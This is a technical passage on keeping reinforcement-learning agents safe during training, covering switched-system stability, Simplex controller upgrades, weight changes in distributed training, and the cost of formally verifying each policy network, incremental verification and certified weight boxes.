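Control engineers have studied this problem for decades. *Basic problems in stability and design of switched systems* (Liberzon and Morse, 1999) defines a switched system as a family of subsystems plus a rule for switching between them. *Stability Criteria for Switched and Hybrid Systems*, a survey by Shorten, Wirth and colleagues, gives a car with a manual gearbox as one example. It mostly concerns stability, which means roughly that a system that starts near its resting point stays near it. Stability is not the same as never crashing, but it can fail in the same way, because switching between stable systems can produce an unstable one.

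For example, suppose the state is a pair of numbers $(x, y)$. Rule 1 replaces it with $(2y, 0)$, and rule 2 replaces it with $(0, 2x)$. Applying either rule twice brings any state to $(0, 0)$. But if the rules alternate, starting from $(1, 0)$ with rule 2, the state goes to $(0, 2)$, $(4, 0)$, $(0, 8)$ and keeps growing without limit.

The standard tool is a Lyapunov function, a number computed from the state, rather like energy, that never rises while the system runs. The states where it is below a given level therefore form an invariant. A single Lyapunov function that works for every subsystem is the counterpart of a shared invariant, and it makes the system stable however it switches. Deciding whether a system is stable under arbitrary switching is hard in general, and the survey cites NP-hardness and undecidability results.

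*Stability of Switched and Hybrid Systems* (Branicky, 1993) allows each subsystem its own function and adds a condition at the switches. Whenever a subsystem becomes active again, its function must have a lower value than when that subsystem was last switched out. This suits a gearbox, which returns to the same few gears. It is much less useful in training, where each policy normally appears once. The condition then never applies, and Branicky's proof relies on starting inside nested regions, one for each subsystem. A run with 488 policies would need 488 regions, and the innermost might be tiny.

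Another approach is to switch slowly. If every subsystem is stable, a long enough minimum time between switches, called the dwell time, keeps the whole system stable because each subsystem has time to settle before the next takes over. The four-state example never settles. Policy 1 is in A after every odd number of steps, so a switch after 1,001 steps causes the same failure as a switch after one. *Switching Among Feedback-Linearizing Output Sets (Melds)* (2025) finds a similar limit for a class of continuous controllers, where longer dwell times damp the disturbance from a switch but can't make up for incompatible targets. Even with a suitable dwell time, the state may stray between switches. In *Stability of Switched Affine Systems* (2022), each subsystem has a set it cannot leave on its own, but the switched system can leave these sets, so the analysis needs an additional "security" set.

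The engineering problem closest to training on a live system is replacing a controller while the plant is running. In the 1990s, researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute built the Simplex architecture to do this. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because a faulty upgrade could halt production. The usual safeguard of the time, having several computers vote on each output, didn't help. If a minority ran the new software, the others outvoted them, and if a majority ran it, a bug in it took down the system.

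A Simplex upgrade goes through four stages:

1. The system creates the new controller next to the old one.
2. The new controller receives live data and computes outputs, which the system monitors but doesn't use.
3. The system waits for those outputs to settle.
4. It turns the old controller off and the new one on.

Waiting for the outputs to settle reduces the jolt at the switch, but it doesn't prove that the new controller is safe from the current state, so Simplex has a separate safety controller that can take over. In one demonstration, a personal computer balanced an inverted pendulum while Sha and colleagues invited the audience to rewrite the running control software, and even to introduce bugs. The bugs could not make the control worse than it had been. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor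 manufacturing process.

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) explains why this works. The safety controller has a set of recoverable states, and from any of them it can keep the system inside the set forever. A monitor hands control to it before the system can leave the set, typically when the state comes within a margin of the boundary that allows for one more time step. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that any unverified controller may run inside the set. Simplex therefore uses the safety controller's invariant for all upgrades, so nobody has to find one for each new version.

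However, a small recoverable set leaves the new controller little freedom. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) addresses this by using several verified safety controllers instead of one. The four-state problem then recurs among the safety controllers, so the paper treats them as a switched system to work out when switching between them is safe.

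### Copies of the network in distributed training

Large training systems use actors, which run copies of the network to gather data, and a learner, which updates the weights. In *IMPALA* (2018), an actor fetches the latest weights before gathering each trajectory (the record of one stretch of experience). By the time the learner uses that trajectory, its weights may be several updates ahead of those the actor used to gather it.

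Each version of the weights must have a valid proof before the learner sends it to any actor. Later updates don't invalidate that proof, so stale weights are a problem for learning but not for safety. Versions that never leave the learner need no proof. *GLM-5* (2026), the report on a language model of that name, describes a system that sends new weights to the actors once every $K$ updates, so only one version in $K$ would need checking.

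Many recent systems for language models change the weights in mid-trajectory. The reason is speed. Some answers are far longer than others, and if every actor waits for the longest one before loading new weights, expensive processors sit idle. Piché, Kamalloo and colleagues (2025), in *PipelineRL*, instead pause generation briefly, load the new weights and carry on with the unfinished text. They credit Espeholt, Marinier and colleagues (2019), in *SEED RL*, with an earlier version of the idea for video games. Up to the notation, the behaviour policy is now a splice of successive checkpoints:

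$$\mu = \mu_C(x_{1:t_1})\;\cdots\;\mu_{C+g}(x_{t_g:t_{g+1}} \mid x_{1:t_g}).$$

Checkpoint $C$ generates the first stretch of text, and later checkpoints continue the text so far. In one experiment, the weights changed every 64 tokens (words or parts of words) in texts of up to 2,048 tokens.

*PipelineRL* learned about twice as fast as the conventional method on mathematics problems, where nothing the model wrote could do damage. But it would give a verifier many more networks to check. The conventional baseline changed the acting policy every 32 updates, so about 31 versions generated data over 1,000 updates. *PipelineRL* sends out new weights after every update, which would mean about 1,000 versions over the same period.

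Piché and colleagues also measured how closely the spliced policy resembles the newest checkpoint, and found it closer than a policy that is simply out of date. This is reassuring for learning, but the result concerns average behaviour, so policies 1 and 2 could still disagree in state A even if they agreed in a million others.

To save time, a language model stores intermediate results for the text so far, known as the KV cache. *PipelineRL* keeps the old cache after a weight change, and so does *Olmo 3* (2025), which reports up to four times the speed on the same hardware from such updates. The new weights then compute the next token from results that the old weights produced. This combination matches no checkpoint, so a proof about the new checkpoint alone would not cover it. Another system, AReaL, discards the cache and recomputes it with the new weights, according to *Adaptive Scheduling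 Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Each token then comes from a single set of weights, although the policy still changes partway through the text.

Agents that use tools are the more worrying case, because their early actions have already changed something when the new weights arrive. *MOLT* (2026) and *INTELLECT-3* (2025) both continue unfinished trajectories under new weights. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026) never changes the weights while the model is writing a response, but a task may still pass from one version to the next between responses. For example, one version might move a user's files to a temporary folder, reorganise the original folder and move the files back, while a later version works in place and begins by emptying the temporary folder. Both are harmless from a clean start, but if the second takes over while the files are in the temporary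 folder, it deletes them.

*DORA* (2026) describes the choice in a form that a verifier could use. It adds the version number $i$ to the state $s$, making it $(s, i)$, and writes $q(i' \mid i)$ for the probability that version $i'$ acts at the next step. *DORA* keeps one version for a whole trajectory, so $i$ never changes during it. In systems that swap in a new version mid-trajectory, $i$ changes with some probability $\sigma > 0$. In the four-state example, the pair $(A, 2)$ is reachable only if the version can change mid-trajectory, and the step after it leads to U. A worst-case proof does not depend on the size of $\sigma$, as long as it is positive.

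The safer rule, changing weights only between trajectories, can be practical. *DORA* and *Laminar* (2025) generate each trajectory with a single version, and *Laminar* reports that the learner is typically fewer than three versions ahead when a trajectory finishes. *K2-Horizon* (2026) used both rules for different parts of its training. It notes that pausing between batches wastes the most time on long agentic tasks, which are also the tasks where a mid-task switch is most likely to do harm.

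Published figures on staleness often combine two delays. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the staleness that builds up while a trajectory is in progress from the staleness that builds up while finished data waits for the learner. Only the first can involve a change of the acting policy. Algorithms can correct for both by reweighting old data in the update, but this affects only what is learned from the data and cannot change the actions already taken.

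Even without delay, the copy of the network that acts may differ from the copy being trained. Piché and colleagues list two causes besides old weights: quantization, which stores weights at lower precision to save time and memory, and differences between the training and generation software. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) stores the probability the actor assigned to each token during generation, because recomputing it later may give a different number. A verifier should therefore check the network exactly as the actor runs it, with the rounded weights, or prove a result with enough margin to cover the difference.

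### Networks that never choose an action

A training run usually involves several networks, and most of them don't need this kind of proof. *Jet-RL* (2026) lists four in a standard setup for language models. The actor writes the responses, a reward model scores them, and a critic estimates how much reward to expect. A reference model, often a copy of the original actor, helps stop the actor from changing too fast. A badly wrong critic may lead to a terrible next actor, but that actor needs its own proof before it runs.

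Any network used to choose actions while data is gathered is part of the behaviour policy, so the proof has to cover it. Some agents use a learned model to plan ahead, or a critic to pick between candidate actions. In Recovery RL, a "safety critic" estimates the risk of each proposed action, and a recovery policy takes over if the estimate is too high. If the critic underestimates the risk, the dangerous action goes ahead.

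Some results can be proved whatever the extra network outputs. In *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees*, Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko (2026) use a critic at each step to choose between a learned policy and a fallback controller that provably reaches a goal. Under their assumptions, the combination also reaches the goal, and proving this doesn't require verifying the critic's weights. However, the method doesn't prevent unsafe states on the way.

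## What it costs to verify every network, and how far old proofs can be reused

Every network that chooses actions during a training run needs its own proof before it acts, and a run can contain hundreds or millions of such networks. Anderson and colleagues considered this infeasible in 2020, because leading verification tools had failed to verify any of their benchmark networks within half an hour. Tools have since improved, but whether verifying every network is now feasible depends on how long one proof takes and how much of it can be reused for the next network, which often differs only slightly.

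### Why one proof is hard

Most networks that verifiers handle consist of layers of ReLUs (rectified linear units). A ReLU computes a weighted sum $z$ of its inputs and outputs $\max(0, z)$, so it is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output of $z$. If we knew which units were on, the network would reduce to a linear function, which is easy to check. But the pattern of on and off units changes with the input. The cruise controller from the NNV paper has five layers of 20 neurons, so if they are all ReLUs, there are $2^{100}$ possible patterns, or about $10^{30}$.

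Most of these patterns can't occur. Suppose the network's only inputs are the gap and the closing speed. Each unit in the first layer then switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs, and 20 lines cut a plane into at most 211 pieces. Each later layer can cut every existing piece into at most 211 smaller ones, so five layers give at most $211^5$ pieces, or about $4 \times 10^{11}$. That is far below $10^{30}$ but still too many to check one at a time, and the limit rises steeply with the number of inputs.

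Marzari and colleagues note that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a bad output somewhere in a set of inputs is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every case quickly, and most computer scientists believe none exists. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and many individual networks are easy to verify, but a verifier inside a training loop has to handle whatever network training produces.

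In practice, most exact verifiers use branch and bound, which repeats the splitting described earlier until the bounds settle every piece. Wei and Liu (2021), in *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates*, give a small example in which the input $x$ lies between −5 and 3 and the output should stay between −2 and 12. A network that reproduces their numbers is

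$$y = 2\max(0, -x) + \max(0, x).$$

The first unit outputs at most 5 and the second at most 3, so the quick bound on $y$ is $2 \cdot 5 + 3 = 13$. This is over the limit, but $y$ could reach 13 only if $x$ were −5 and 3 at the same time. If the verifier splits the inputs at −1, the second unit is off throughout the left part, where $y$ lies between 2 and 10. In the right part, the bounds on $y$ are 0 and 5. Both parts satisfy the requirement, so the proof is complete.

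The verifier can also split on a unit instead of an input, so that the unit is on in one branch and off in the other. Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) explain in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* that this scales better than splitting on inputs when the input has many dimensions, as an image does. Only ambiguous units, whose bounds allow them to be either on or off, need a split. Splitting on all $n$ ambiguous units makes the answer exact but can take $2^n$ rounds of bounding.

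A verifier can compute tighter bounds, which takes longer but requires fewer splits, or compute loose bounds quickly and split many more times. Poorly chosen splits waste time in either case. In Wei and Liu's experiments, bounding the pieces created by splitting took up to 99.4% of the total time.

### Why longer drives are harder to prove safe

Everything so far concerns a single output. A closed-loop proof has to cover many steps of the car's motion, and the bounds usually get looser over those steps.

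Suppose a controller tries to keep a gap of 20 metres. Once a second it reads the gap and sets the next second's closing speed to half of whatever exceeds 20 metres. Write $e$ for the excess gap and $v$ for the closing speed:

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - v_t, \qquad v_{t+1} = \tfrac{1}{2} e_t.$$

The drive starts with $e$ between −2 and 2 metres and $v$ between −1 and 1 m/s. The controller is good. Applying these equations four times turns $(e, v)$ into $(-e/4, -v/4)$, so the error shrinks to a quarter of its size every four seconds. The gap always stays within 3 metres of its target.

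Now suppose the verifier draws a new box around the reachable states every second. To bound the next gap, it has to combine the largest gap in the box with the speed that would enlarge it most, even if the two never occur together. If the box extends $a$ metres and $b$ m/s either side of the target, the next one extends $a + b$ and $a/2$. The bound on the gap error grows from 2 metres to 7.5 after four seconds and 26.1 after eight. By then the box includes negative gaps, so the verifier can't rule out a crash, even though the real car is within 13 centimetres of its target.

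The verifier could instead track how the gap and the speed depend on each other. This is easy for the two equations above but much harder for a neural network, because the verifier has to treat the whole drive as one very deep network in which the policy and the model of the environment alternate. *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models* (Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik, 2024) takes this approach, using a ReLU network as the model of the environment. Each further step adds another copy of both networks, and so more ambiguous units. As the number of steps grows, the verifier needs more memory, and its bounds loosen if the budget for splitting is fixed.

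An inductive invariant would avoid the problem, but even when the engineers have one, training may produce a network that doesn't keep the car inside the invariant.

### How fast current tools are

In a July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues compared tools from VNN-COMP, a competition for neural-network verifiers. They tested the tools on policies for aircraft collision avoidance, the standard tasks CartPole and LunarLander, and an aircraft task called Dubin's rejoin. As the number of properties grew, the tools that rely on fast approximate bounds consistently outperformed exact solvers. All the properties concerned single outputs under sensor noise.

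They could make no such comparison for multi-step verification because the field has no standard benchmarks, so there is no agreed figure in 2026 for how long a closed-loop proof takes. They attribute the lack of benchmarks to the difficulty of modelling environments, uncertainty and requirements that extend over time, and they call scalability the dominant bottleneck.

The survey does list running times for a related task, mapping all the inputs for which a policy chooses an unsafe action. On VCAS, a collision-avoidance problem, an exact method took 6,352 seconds, or about an hour and three quarters. PREMAP, an approximate method, took 12.8 seconds and found 90.8% of the unsafe region. PREMAP took 32 seconds on CartPole, 85 on LunarLander and 656 on Dubin's rejoin, and found between 75% and 79% of the unsafe region in each. Methods that rely partly on sampling were mostly faster (one, RF-ProVe,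 took between 0.3 and 66 seconds), but their guarantees are only probabilistic.

These numbers measure how much time an approximation can save, not how long a safety proof takes. A map that covers 79% of the unsafe region helps an engineer see where a policy fails, but a safety proof has to show that no unsafe region exists. Mapping every unsafe input is also harder than deciding whether there are any, so a verifier that only has to decide may finish sooner.

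### The time for a whole run

In the earlier example of a million-step run, 488 networks gather data. At 30 minutes per proof, verifying them all takes 244 hours, or about ten days, while the driving takes only 28 hours at ten decisions a second. The car would alternate between driving for less than three and a half minutes and waiting half an hour for the next proof.

Some algorithms, such as DDPG, commonly update the network after every step. If every updated network gathered data, a million-step run would use a million networks. Verifying them at half an hour each would take 57 years, and even at one second each it would take almost 12 days.

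| Time per proof | 488 networks | 1,000,000 networks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 10 days | 57 years |
| 3 minutes | 24 hours | 5.7 years |
| 1 second | 8 minutes | 12 days |

The three-minute figure is VESPA's median time for a CartPole decision tree. The half-hour figure is a lower bound from Anderson and colleagues in 2020. They reported only that the tools hadn't finished within half an hour, so the true times for their benchmarks were longer, perhaps much longer. Today's tools may need far less time for a small network and a simple property. Anderson and colleagues' runs were 100,000 to 400,000 steps rather than a million, but even 100,000 half-hour proofs would take almost six years.

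Extra computers can speed up each proof by checking its pieces in parallel, but they can't start on the next network early. That network doesn't exist until the current one has driven and the algorithm has learned from the result, so the waiting times for successive networks add up.

A simpler way to save time is to release fewer versions, as GLM-5's training system does. Suppose a learner updates a million times and each proof takes half an hour. Sending the car a new version only once every 1,000 updates cuts the total proof time from 57 years to three weeks. The acting network then lags behind the one in training, which off-policy algorithms can tolerate to some degree. This is probably the first thing to try, and it needs no progress in verification.

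### What happens after an "unknown"

The table assumes that every proof succeeds. If the verifier returns "unknown", the new network is not allowed to act, and the verifier may not reach an answer even with more computing time.

The engineers can safely continue training by leaving the last verified network in control and using the data it gathers. This suits an off-policy algorithm better than PPO, which relies on data from a policy close to the one it is improving. The longer the old network stays in control, the less its data resembles the data the new network would gather.

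Another option is to discard the update and try again. Retrying with the same data and settings would produce much the same update. Fresh data would come from the same policy, so on average it would push the weights in the same direction. Learning can therefore stall at the limit of what the verifier can prove, even though the policy may still be far from unsafe. A smaller update might pass, but taking many small updates requires more proofs and can stall at the same limit.

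The learner may also have to pass through networks that fail verification to reach a better policy. In that case, it can keep updating without letting those networks act, and submit a new candidate only once it has moved past them, but it must do this without any data from them.

Wu and colleagues describe a way training can get stuck that is specific to proofs over a fixed number of steps. A policy can pass for $k$ steps but finish so close to an obstacle, while still moving towards it, that no small change to the policy will make it pass for $k + 1$ steps. For example, a five-second proof for a cruise controller could end with the car 2 metres behind the lead car and closing at 10 m/s, just before a crash that the proof doesn't cover. They reduce this risk by extending the proof several steps at a time, so that the algorithm has to account for the obstacle before it settles on an approach.

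If the verdict is "unsafe", Wei and Liu's procedure stops the system and requires the network to be repaired, though they leave the repair to future work. The engineers could also use a genuine counterexample to train the network further in a simulator, as VESPA does.

### Networks that pass tests and fail verification

Wu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence on how often ordinary training would produce a network that passes verification. They ran the same verifier on policies from six existing algorithms for safe reinforcement learning, across five tasks: lane following, steering around moving vehicles, and three versions of flying a drone past obstacles. They also tested each policy from ten million sampled starting states.

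| Task | Steps in test | Safe in tests, six existing algorithms | Longest full proof, six existing algorithms | Longest full proof, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | 80 | 99.9% | 7–8 steps | 80 steps |
| Moving vehicles | 50 | 87.8–94.2% | 6–13 steps | 50 steps |
| 2D drone, fixed obstacles | 50 | 83.4–99.9% | 3–14 steps | 50 steps |
| 2D drone, moving obstacles | 50 | 99.1–99.7% | 2–8 steps | 50 steps |
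| 3D drone, fixed obstacles | 15 | 63.6–89.4% | 1–4 steps | 15 steps |

A full proof has to cover every starting state, and no existing algorithm got one for more than 14 steps, even though several of the policies looked excellent in tests.

Part of this is because some policies do fail. Wu and colleagues cut off the decimals instead of rounding, so 99.9% means that the tests found failures. A lane-following policy that fails from one start in 2,000 should not get a proof. For most of the lane-following policies, the verifier proved at least 98% of the starting region safe for all 80 steps, which is close to the test results.

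For the drone with moving obstacles, however, the verifier couldn't prove any part of the starting region safe for 50 steps for policies trained by five of the six algorithms, even though more than 99% of the sampled starts were safe. Loose bounds are the more likely explanation, although unsafe starts could in principle have been scattered through almost every piece of the region. If the training loop had strictly required a proof before a policy could gather data, all five policies would have had to wait.

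Wu and colleagues got much longer proofs by training for them. Their algorithm computes the box of states that the policy might reach and adds a penalty if the box overlaps an obstacle. For an obstacle between positions $a$ and $b$ and a box from $x_{lb}$ to $x_{ub}$, the penalty is

$$C_R = \max(x_{ub} - a,\, 0)\cdot\max(b - x_{lb},\, 0),$$

which is zero if the box misses the obstacle. The penalty depends smoothly enough on the weights for the training algorithm to reduce it. It can do so by steering further from the obstacle or by making the policy's behaviour easier to bound, and for the purpose of getting a proof both are equally good.

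The algorithm starts with proofs of one step and works up to the full horizon. It keeps a list of starting regions that came close to failing at earlier stages and continues to train on them, because otherwise a policy that learns to be safe at step 30 can become unsafe at step 10. If one network can't cover all the starting states, the method trains more networks for the rest and selects which one to use based on the starting state.

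Verifying every network lowers performance in some tasks. In lane following, the average reward was 214, compared with 383 for the best existing algorithm. In the task with moving vehicles, it was 401, slightly higher than for all six competing algorithms.

The result is encouraging for finished networks but is little evidence about earlier ones. Training starts from a policy that an ordinary algorithm has already trained, and the intermediate networks collect data whether or not they verify. In a run from scratch, few of the early networks are likely to pass verification. Most should fail because they drive badly, and training has not yet made them easy to bound.

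### Starting from the old branch-and-bound tree

Consecutive networks in a training run are usually similar, so it seems wasteful to prove each one safe from scratch. Anderson and colleagues suggested incremental verification as future work. Three years later, Ugare and colleagues published IVAN, a tool that verifies a network and then uses a record of that proof to verify an updated version faster.

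The record is a tree. Its root is the original question, each split adds two branches, and the proof is complete when the verifier has settled every leaf. IVAN reuses the tree in three ways:

1. It starts the new proof at the leaves of the old tree, and so skips the attempts that failed on the old network.
2. It ranks future splits partly by how much they helped last time.
3. It prunes splits that helped very little, which leaves fewer leaves to check.

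To measure how much a split helped, IVAN looks at the lower bound $LB$ that the verifier computed before and after it. The proof needs this bound to reach zero. If a split on unit $r$ divides node $n$ into $n_l$ and $n_r$, its score is the improvement in the worse of the two branches:

$$I(n, r) = \min\big(LB(n_l) - LB(n),\; LB(n_r) - LB(n)\big).$$

If the score is below a threshold, IVAN undoes the split and keeps only one of the two subtrees beneath it. In Ugare and colleagues' small worked example, the verifier takes nine rounds of bounding to prove the updated network safe from scratch, five when it starts from the old leaves, and three after pruning.

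An out-of-date tree can't make the new proof wrong. Its leaves together still cover every input in the original question, and IVAN bounds every leaf again with the new weights. If a leaf no longer passes, IVAN splits it further. A training loop can therefore reuse old trees safely, though a bad tree makes verification slower.

Ugare and colleagues tested IVAN on image classifiers and on ACAS-XU, a set of small networks for aircraft collision avoidance. The updated versions were the same networks with their weights stored at lower precision. The geometric mean speed-up was 2.4 times for the classifiers and 3.8 times for ACAS-XU. In the best case, IVAN was 43 times faster, cutting a proof from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, because pruning had reduced the tree from 345 nodes to 28. IVAN helped most with hard proofs and slightly slowed the easy ones.

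None of these networks came from successive stages of a training run, and every property concerned single outputs. The test closest to a training update was a stress test in which Ugare and colleagues randomly changed every weight in five image classifiers. With changes of 2%, IVAN was between 1.3 and 2 times as fast as starting over. It was slower than starting over for one of the five networks at 5% and for four of them at 10%, because the old tree led it to split in the wrong places.

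With common settings, PPO adjusts the weights about 320 times for each batch of 2,048 steps and moves a weight by up to roughly 0.0003 each time. The adjustments usually partly cancel out, but if they all went in the same direction, the weight would move by about 0.1, which in a small network may be as much as the weight itself. An algorithm that updates after every step makes only one adjustment between versions, which changes a weight of that size by well under 1%. Such an algorithm also produces the most networks, so old trees should be most useful in the runs that have the most networks to verify. This is an estimate, and a test on the saved networks from a real run would be easy and more informative.

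Even if the published speed-ups carried over, they wouldn't be enough for those runs. A 2.4-fold speed-up would cut ten days to about four, which could be acceptable for some projects, but it would only cut 57 years to 24. If every proof sped up as much as the best one, the 57 years would still take 16 months. Cutting the time per proof from half an hour to one second would require an 1,800-fold speed-up.

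### Margins and unchanged layers

Wei and Liu proposed reusing branches in a similar way two years earlier, for networks that continue to adapt after deployment. Their method keeps the final pieces from the last proof and checks the new network on those pieces first. In the example above, the old proof split the inputs at −1. If an update raises the weight of 2 to 2.1, the bounds on the two pieces become 2.1 to 10.5 and 0 to 5.1. Both are still within the limits, so the new proof needs no further splitting.

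They also try to avoid the check. In the example, the largest output is five times the first weight, so this weight could rise to 2.4 before the output exceeded 12. A verifier that stores this margin can approve any update within it without computing new bounds. The margin is harder to calculate for a deep network because a change in one layer affects every layer after it.

Ugare and colleagues derive such a margin for the case where only the last layer changes. Suppose the old proof showed that the quantity of interest, a weighted sum of the outputs with weights $C$, stays at least $m$ above zero on every leaf. Let $\eta$ be the largest size of the signal that enters the last layer. A change of size $\delta$ in that layer's weights can lower the quantity by at most $\|C\|\,\delta\,\eta$, so the old tree still proves the property if

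$$\delta \le \frac{m}{\|C\|\,\eta}.$$

Wei and Liu's third idea also works best when few layers change. The verifier computes bounds layer by layer, so it can keep its results for all the layers before the first one that changed. If engineers retrain only the last layer of a vision system, this saves most of the work. Reinforcement learning normally changes every layer at every update, so the verifier can't reuse any of these results. Engineers could freeze the early layers, but this limits what the agent can learn.

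Wei and Liu report speed-ups of up to 100 times, the best case across their methods. These methods also cover a fixed network whose inputs drift, as in a video stream. Like IVAN, they concern single outputs. They would fit the cruise-control setting if the engineers already had an invariant and only needed to check each new network against it. A margin for one output isn't enough for a drive of many steps, because a small change in the weights alters the states the car reaches, and therefore the inputs to the next step.

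### Savings that stay within one network

Wu and colleagues also describe their method as incremental and write in their abstract that it reuses information from earlier verification runs. But the mechanism in the paper divides the steps into stages instead. To bound 20 steps, the verifier bounds the first few, draws a box around the result, and uses this box as the starting set for the next few. It therefore doesn't have to build one network 20 steps deep, and each stage needs memory only for its own steps.

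In the lane-following task with 20 steps, 20 rounds of training on one region of starting states took 24.8 seconds with this method and 185.5 seconds without it, a speed-up of about 7.5 times. Stage length also affects whether a proof succeeds. In the example with the 20-metre gap, drawing a new box every second made the boxes grow until they included a crash. If the verifier follows the equations exactly for four seconds before drawing the next box, that box is a quarter the size of the previous one, and the proof can continue indefinitely. The verifier can't follow the steps exactly with ReLU networks, so users have to balance longer stages against memory use.

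This reuse means each proof takes less computation, but it happens only between the time steps of one network. After an update, the first box may be different, so every later box may be too, and the verifier has to compute the whole chain again.

The same is true of learned conflicts. A conflict is a combination of unit settings that a solver has shown to be impossible. In the small example network, the two units compute $\max(0,-x)$ and $\max(0,x)$, so they can never both be on. A solver that has learned this can skip every branch where both are on. Solvers for general logic problems have long stored conflicts and reused them on related problems. In March 2026 researchers did the same for neural networks, assuming the network stays fixed. This could help a good deal with a closed-loop proof, which may require thousands of queries about one network.

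Without this assumption, reusing an old conflict can give a wrong result. Suppose an update turns the second unit into $\max(0, x + 1)$. Both units are now on whenever $x$ is between −1 and 0. A solver that still used the old conflict would skip these inputs, and if they included a violation, it would report an unsafe network as safe. IVAN's tree doesn't carry this risk because IVAN uses it only to choose where to split and checks every leaf again, whereas a solver uses a conflict to skip checks. Ugare and colleagues similarly note that general solvers can reuse what they have learned when somebody adds or removes a constraint, but not when the numbers inside the constraints change. To use an old conflict on a new network, the solver would first have to prove that it still holds.

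## Proving a region of weights safe before training moves through it

A verifier that checks one network at a time can't check the next one until training produces it. A verifier can instead prove in advance that every network whose weights lie in a given region is safe. The region is usually a box, which sets a lower and an upper limit for each weight.

Once the verifier has certified a box, the proof covers every update that stays inside it, whichever algorithm produced the update. Checking a new network then takes two comparisons per weight, one against each limit. If an update would leave the box, the software can clip the weights back to their limits or request a new box. If each box lasted for 1,000 updates, this would save as many proofs as releasing only one version in 1,000, while still allowing every version to act. However, a box is harder to verify than a single network, and a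 large box is harder to verify than a small one.

### A policy with one weight

Suppose the state $x$ is a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and the car is safe while $x$ is between −1 and 1 metre. The policy has a single weight $k$ and corrects the position by $-kx$, so the next state is $x - kx$, or $(1-k)x$. Every $k$ from 0 to 2 keeps the car in the lane. If $k$ is above 2, the car overshoots the centre by more at each step.

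The simplest way to bound the next state for every policy in the box with $k$ between 0.5 and 1.5 is interval arithmetic, which replaces each quantity with a range and combines the extremes. Since $x$ lies in $[-1, 1]$ and $kx$ in $[-1.5, 1.5]$, $x - kx$ lies in $[-2.5, 2.5]$. This range is too wide to prove the box safe, although every policy in it is safe. It is too wide because $x$ appears twice, and the calculation allows it to be 1 in one place and −1 in the other. If the next state is written as $(1-k)x$, $x$ appears only once, and the same arithmetic gives the exact range, $[-0.5, 0.5]$.

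The loose version fails even for a single policy. At $k = 1$ the car always returns to the centre, but the bound is $[-2, 2]$. A neural network can rarely be rewritten so conveniently, so verifiers split the states instead. Suppose the lane is split into four strips, each half a metre wide. For $x$ between 0.5 and 1, $kx$ is between 0.25 and 1.5, so $x - kx$ is between −1 and 0.75, which just fits within the lane. The other strips pass too, which certifies the box. With strips of width $h$, the method can certify every $k$ from 0 up to $2 - h$. Four strips therefore reach 1.5 and twenty reach 1.9, but no finite number reaches 2.

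All the policies in this box share an invariant, a set of states that each of them keeps the car in, so the weights can change at any step. Policies that are each safe on their own may not share an invariant, as the two policies in the earlier four-state example show. To allow updates in the middle of a drive, the verifier has to find one invariant that holds for the whole box.

### Interval neural networks

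Wei and Liu apply this idea to full networks by replacing every weight with an interval. In their small example from the previous section, the output had to stay between −2 and 12. Suppose the weight of 2 can range from 1.9 to 2.1. Then the output lies between 1.9 and 10.5 for inputs from −5 to −1, and between 0 and 5.1 for the remaining inputs, so any later network with the weight in that range meets the requirement. The same calculation works when every weight in every layer has its own interval.

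The test covered 100 updates to a network that predicts how a person will move and has 100 neurons in each hidden layer. The intervals were about five times as wide as the largest change in one update.

| Method | Average time per check | Inputs covered by the proof |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 11.55 s | 93.70% |
| Reusing the old branches | 3.90 s | 93.67% |
| Reusing the branches, with intervals | 0.43 s | 93.14% |

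The intervals made checking nine times faster than branch reuse alone and reduced coverage very little. However, none of these methods gave the complete proofs that a training loop would need before letting the network act. The property also concerned only single outputs.

Wei and Liu suggest computing the next set of intervals on another processor while the current set is in use. This is impossible with individual proofs, but computing intervals in advance requires only a rough idea of where training is heading.

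### One invariant for a whole box

*Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021) certifies boxes of weights for the network and its environment together. Its policies draw new random weights at every step. The weight distributions are unbounded, so a few draws would produce a dangerous policy. The researchers therefore reject any draw in which a weight is more than $\varepsilon$ from its mean, and prove that one invariant holds for every network in the remaining box. Since the proof allows different weights at each step, it also covers training updates in the middle of a drive.

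Nobody has to supply the invariant. The method searches for one as follows:

1. A second neural network learns to classify states as inside or outside the invariant.
2. A solver looks for a mistake. This can be a starting state outside the set, an unsafe state inside it, or a state from which some network in the box leads out of it.
3. If the solver finds a mistake, the second network trains on it and the search continues. If there are none, the proof is complete.

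The researchers start with a small $\varepsilon$ and increase it until the search fails or runs out of time. They tried this on an unstable linear system, an inverted pendulum and a collision-avoidance task, with policies of only 16 hidden neurons. The largest boxes they could certify extended 0.5 to 2 standard deviations either side of the mean weights, and the runs took 40 to 877 seconds. All three tasks had exactly known dynamics and no random disturbances.

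Drawing weights from a certified box also solves the problem of exploration noise. Random weights vary the agent's behaviour, as random actions do, but the proof already covers every network in the box.

### Moving the box with the policy

The box around the first policy may be too small to contain a good one. Anderson and colleagues dealt with this in 2020 by computing a new box at every step. They did so for linear policies, in which each action is a weighted sum of the state variables. Their aim was to make a safe linear policy imitate a neural network, as part of a larger method that uses such policies as backup controllers. Each round has four steps:

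1. Start with a box wider than the next gradient step, search it for unsafe policies, and trim it until the verifier can certify what is left.
2. Change the weights to imitate the network more closely.
3. If the new weights are outside the box, move them back inside.
4. Begin again with a new box around the new policy.

If the certified box is at least as large as one gradient step, it doesn't restrict that step. The verifier only has to certify what Anderson and colleagues call a "thin strip" along the path training takes.

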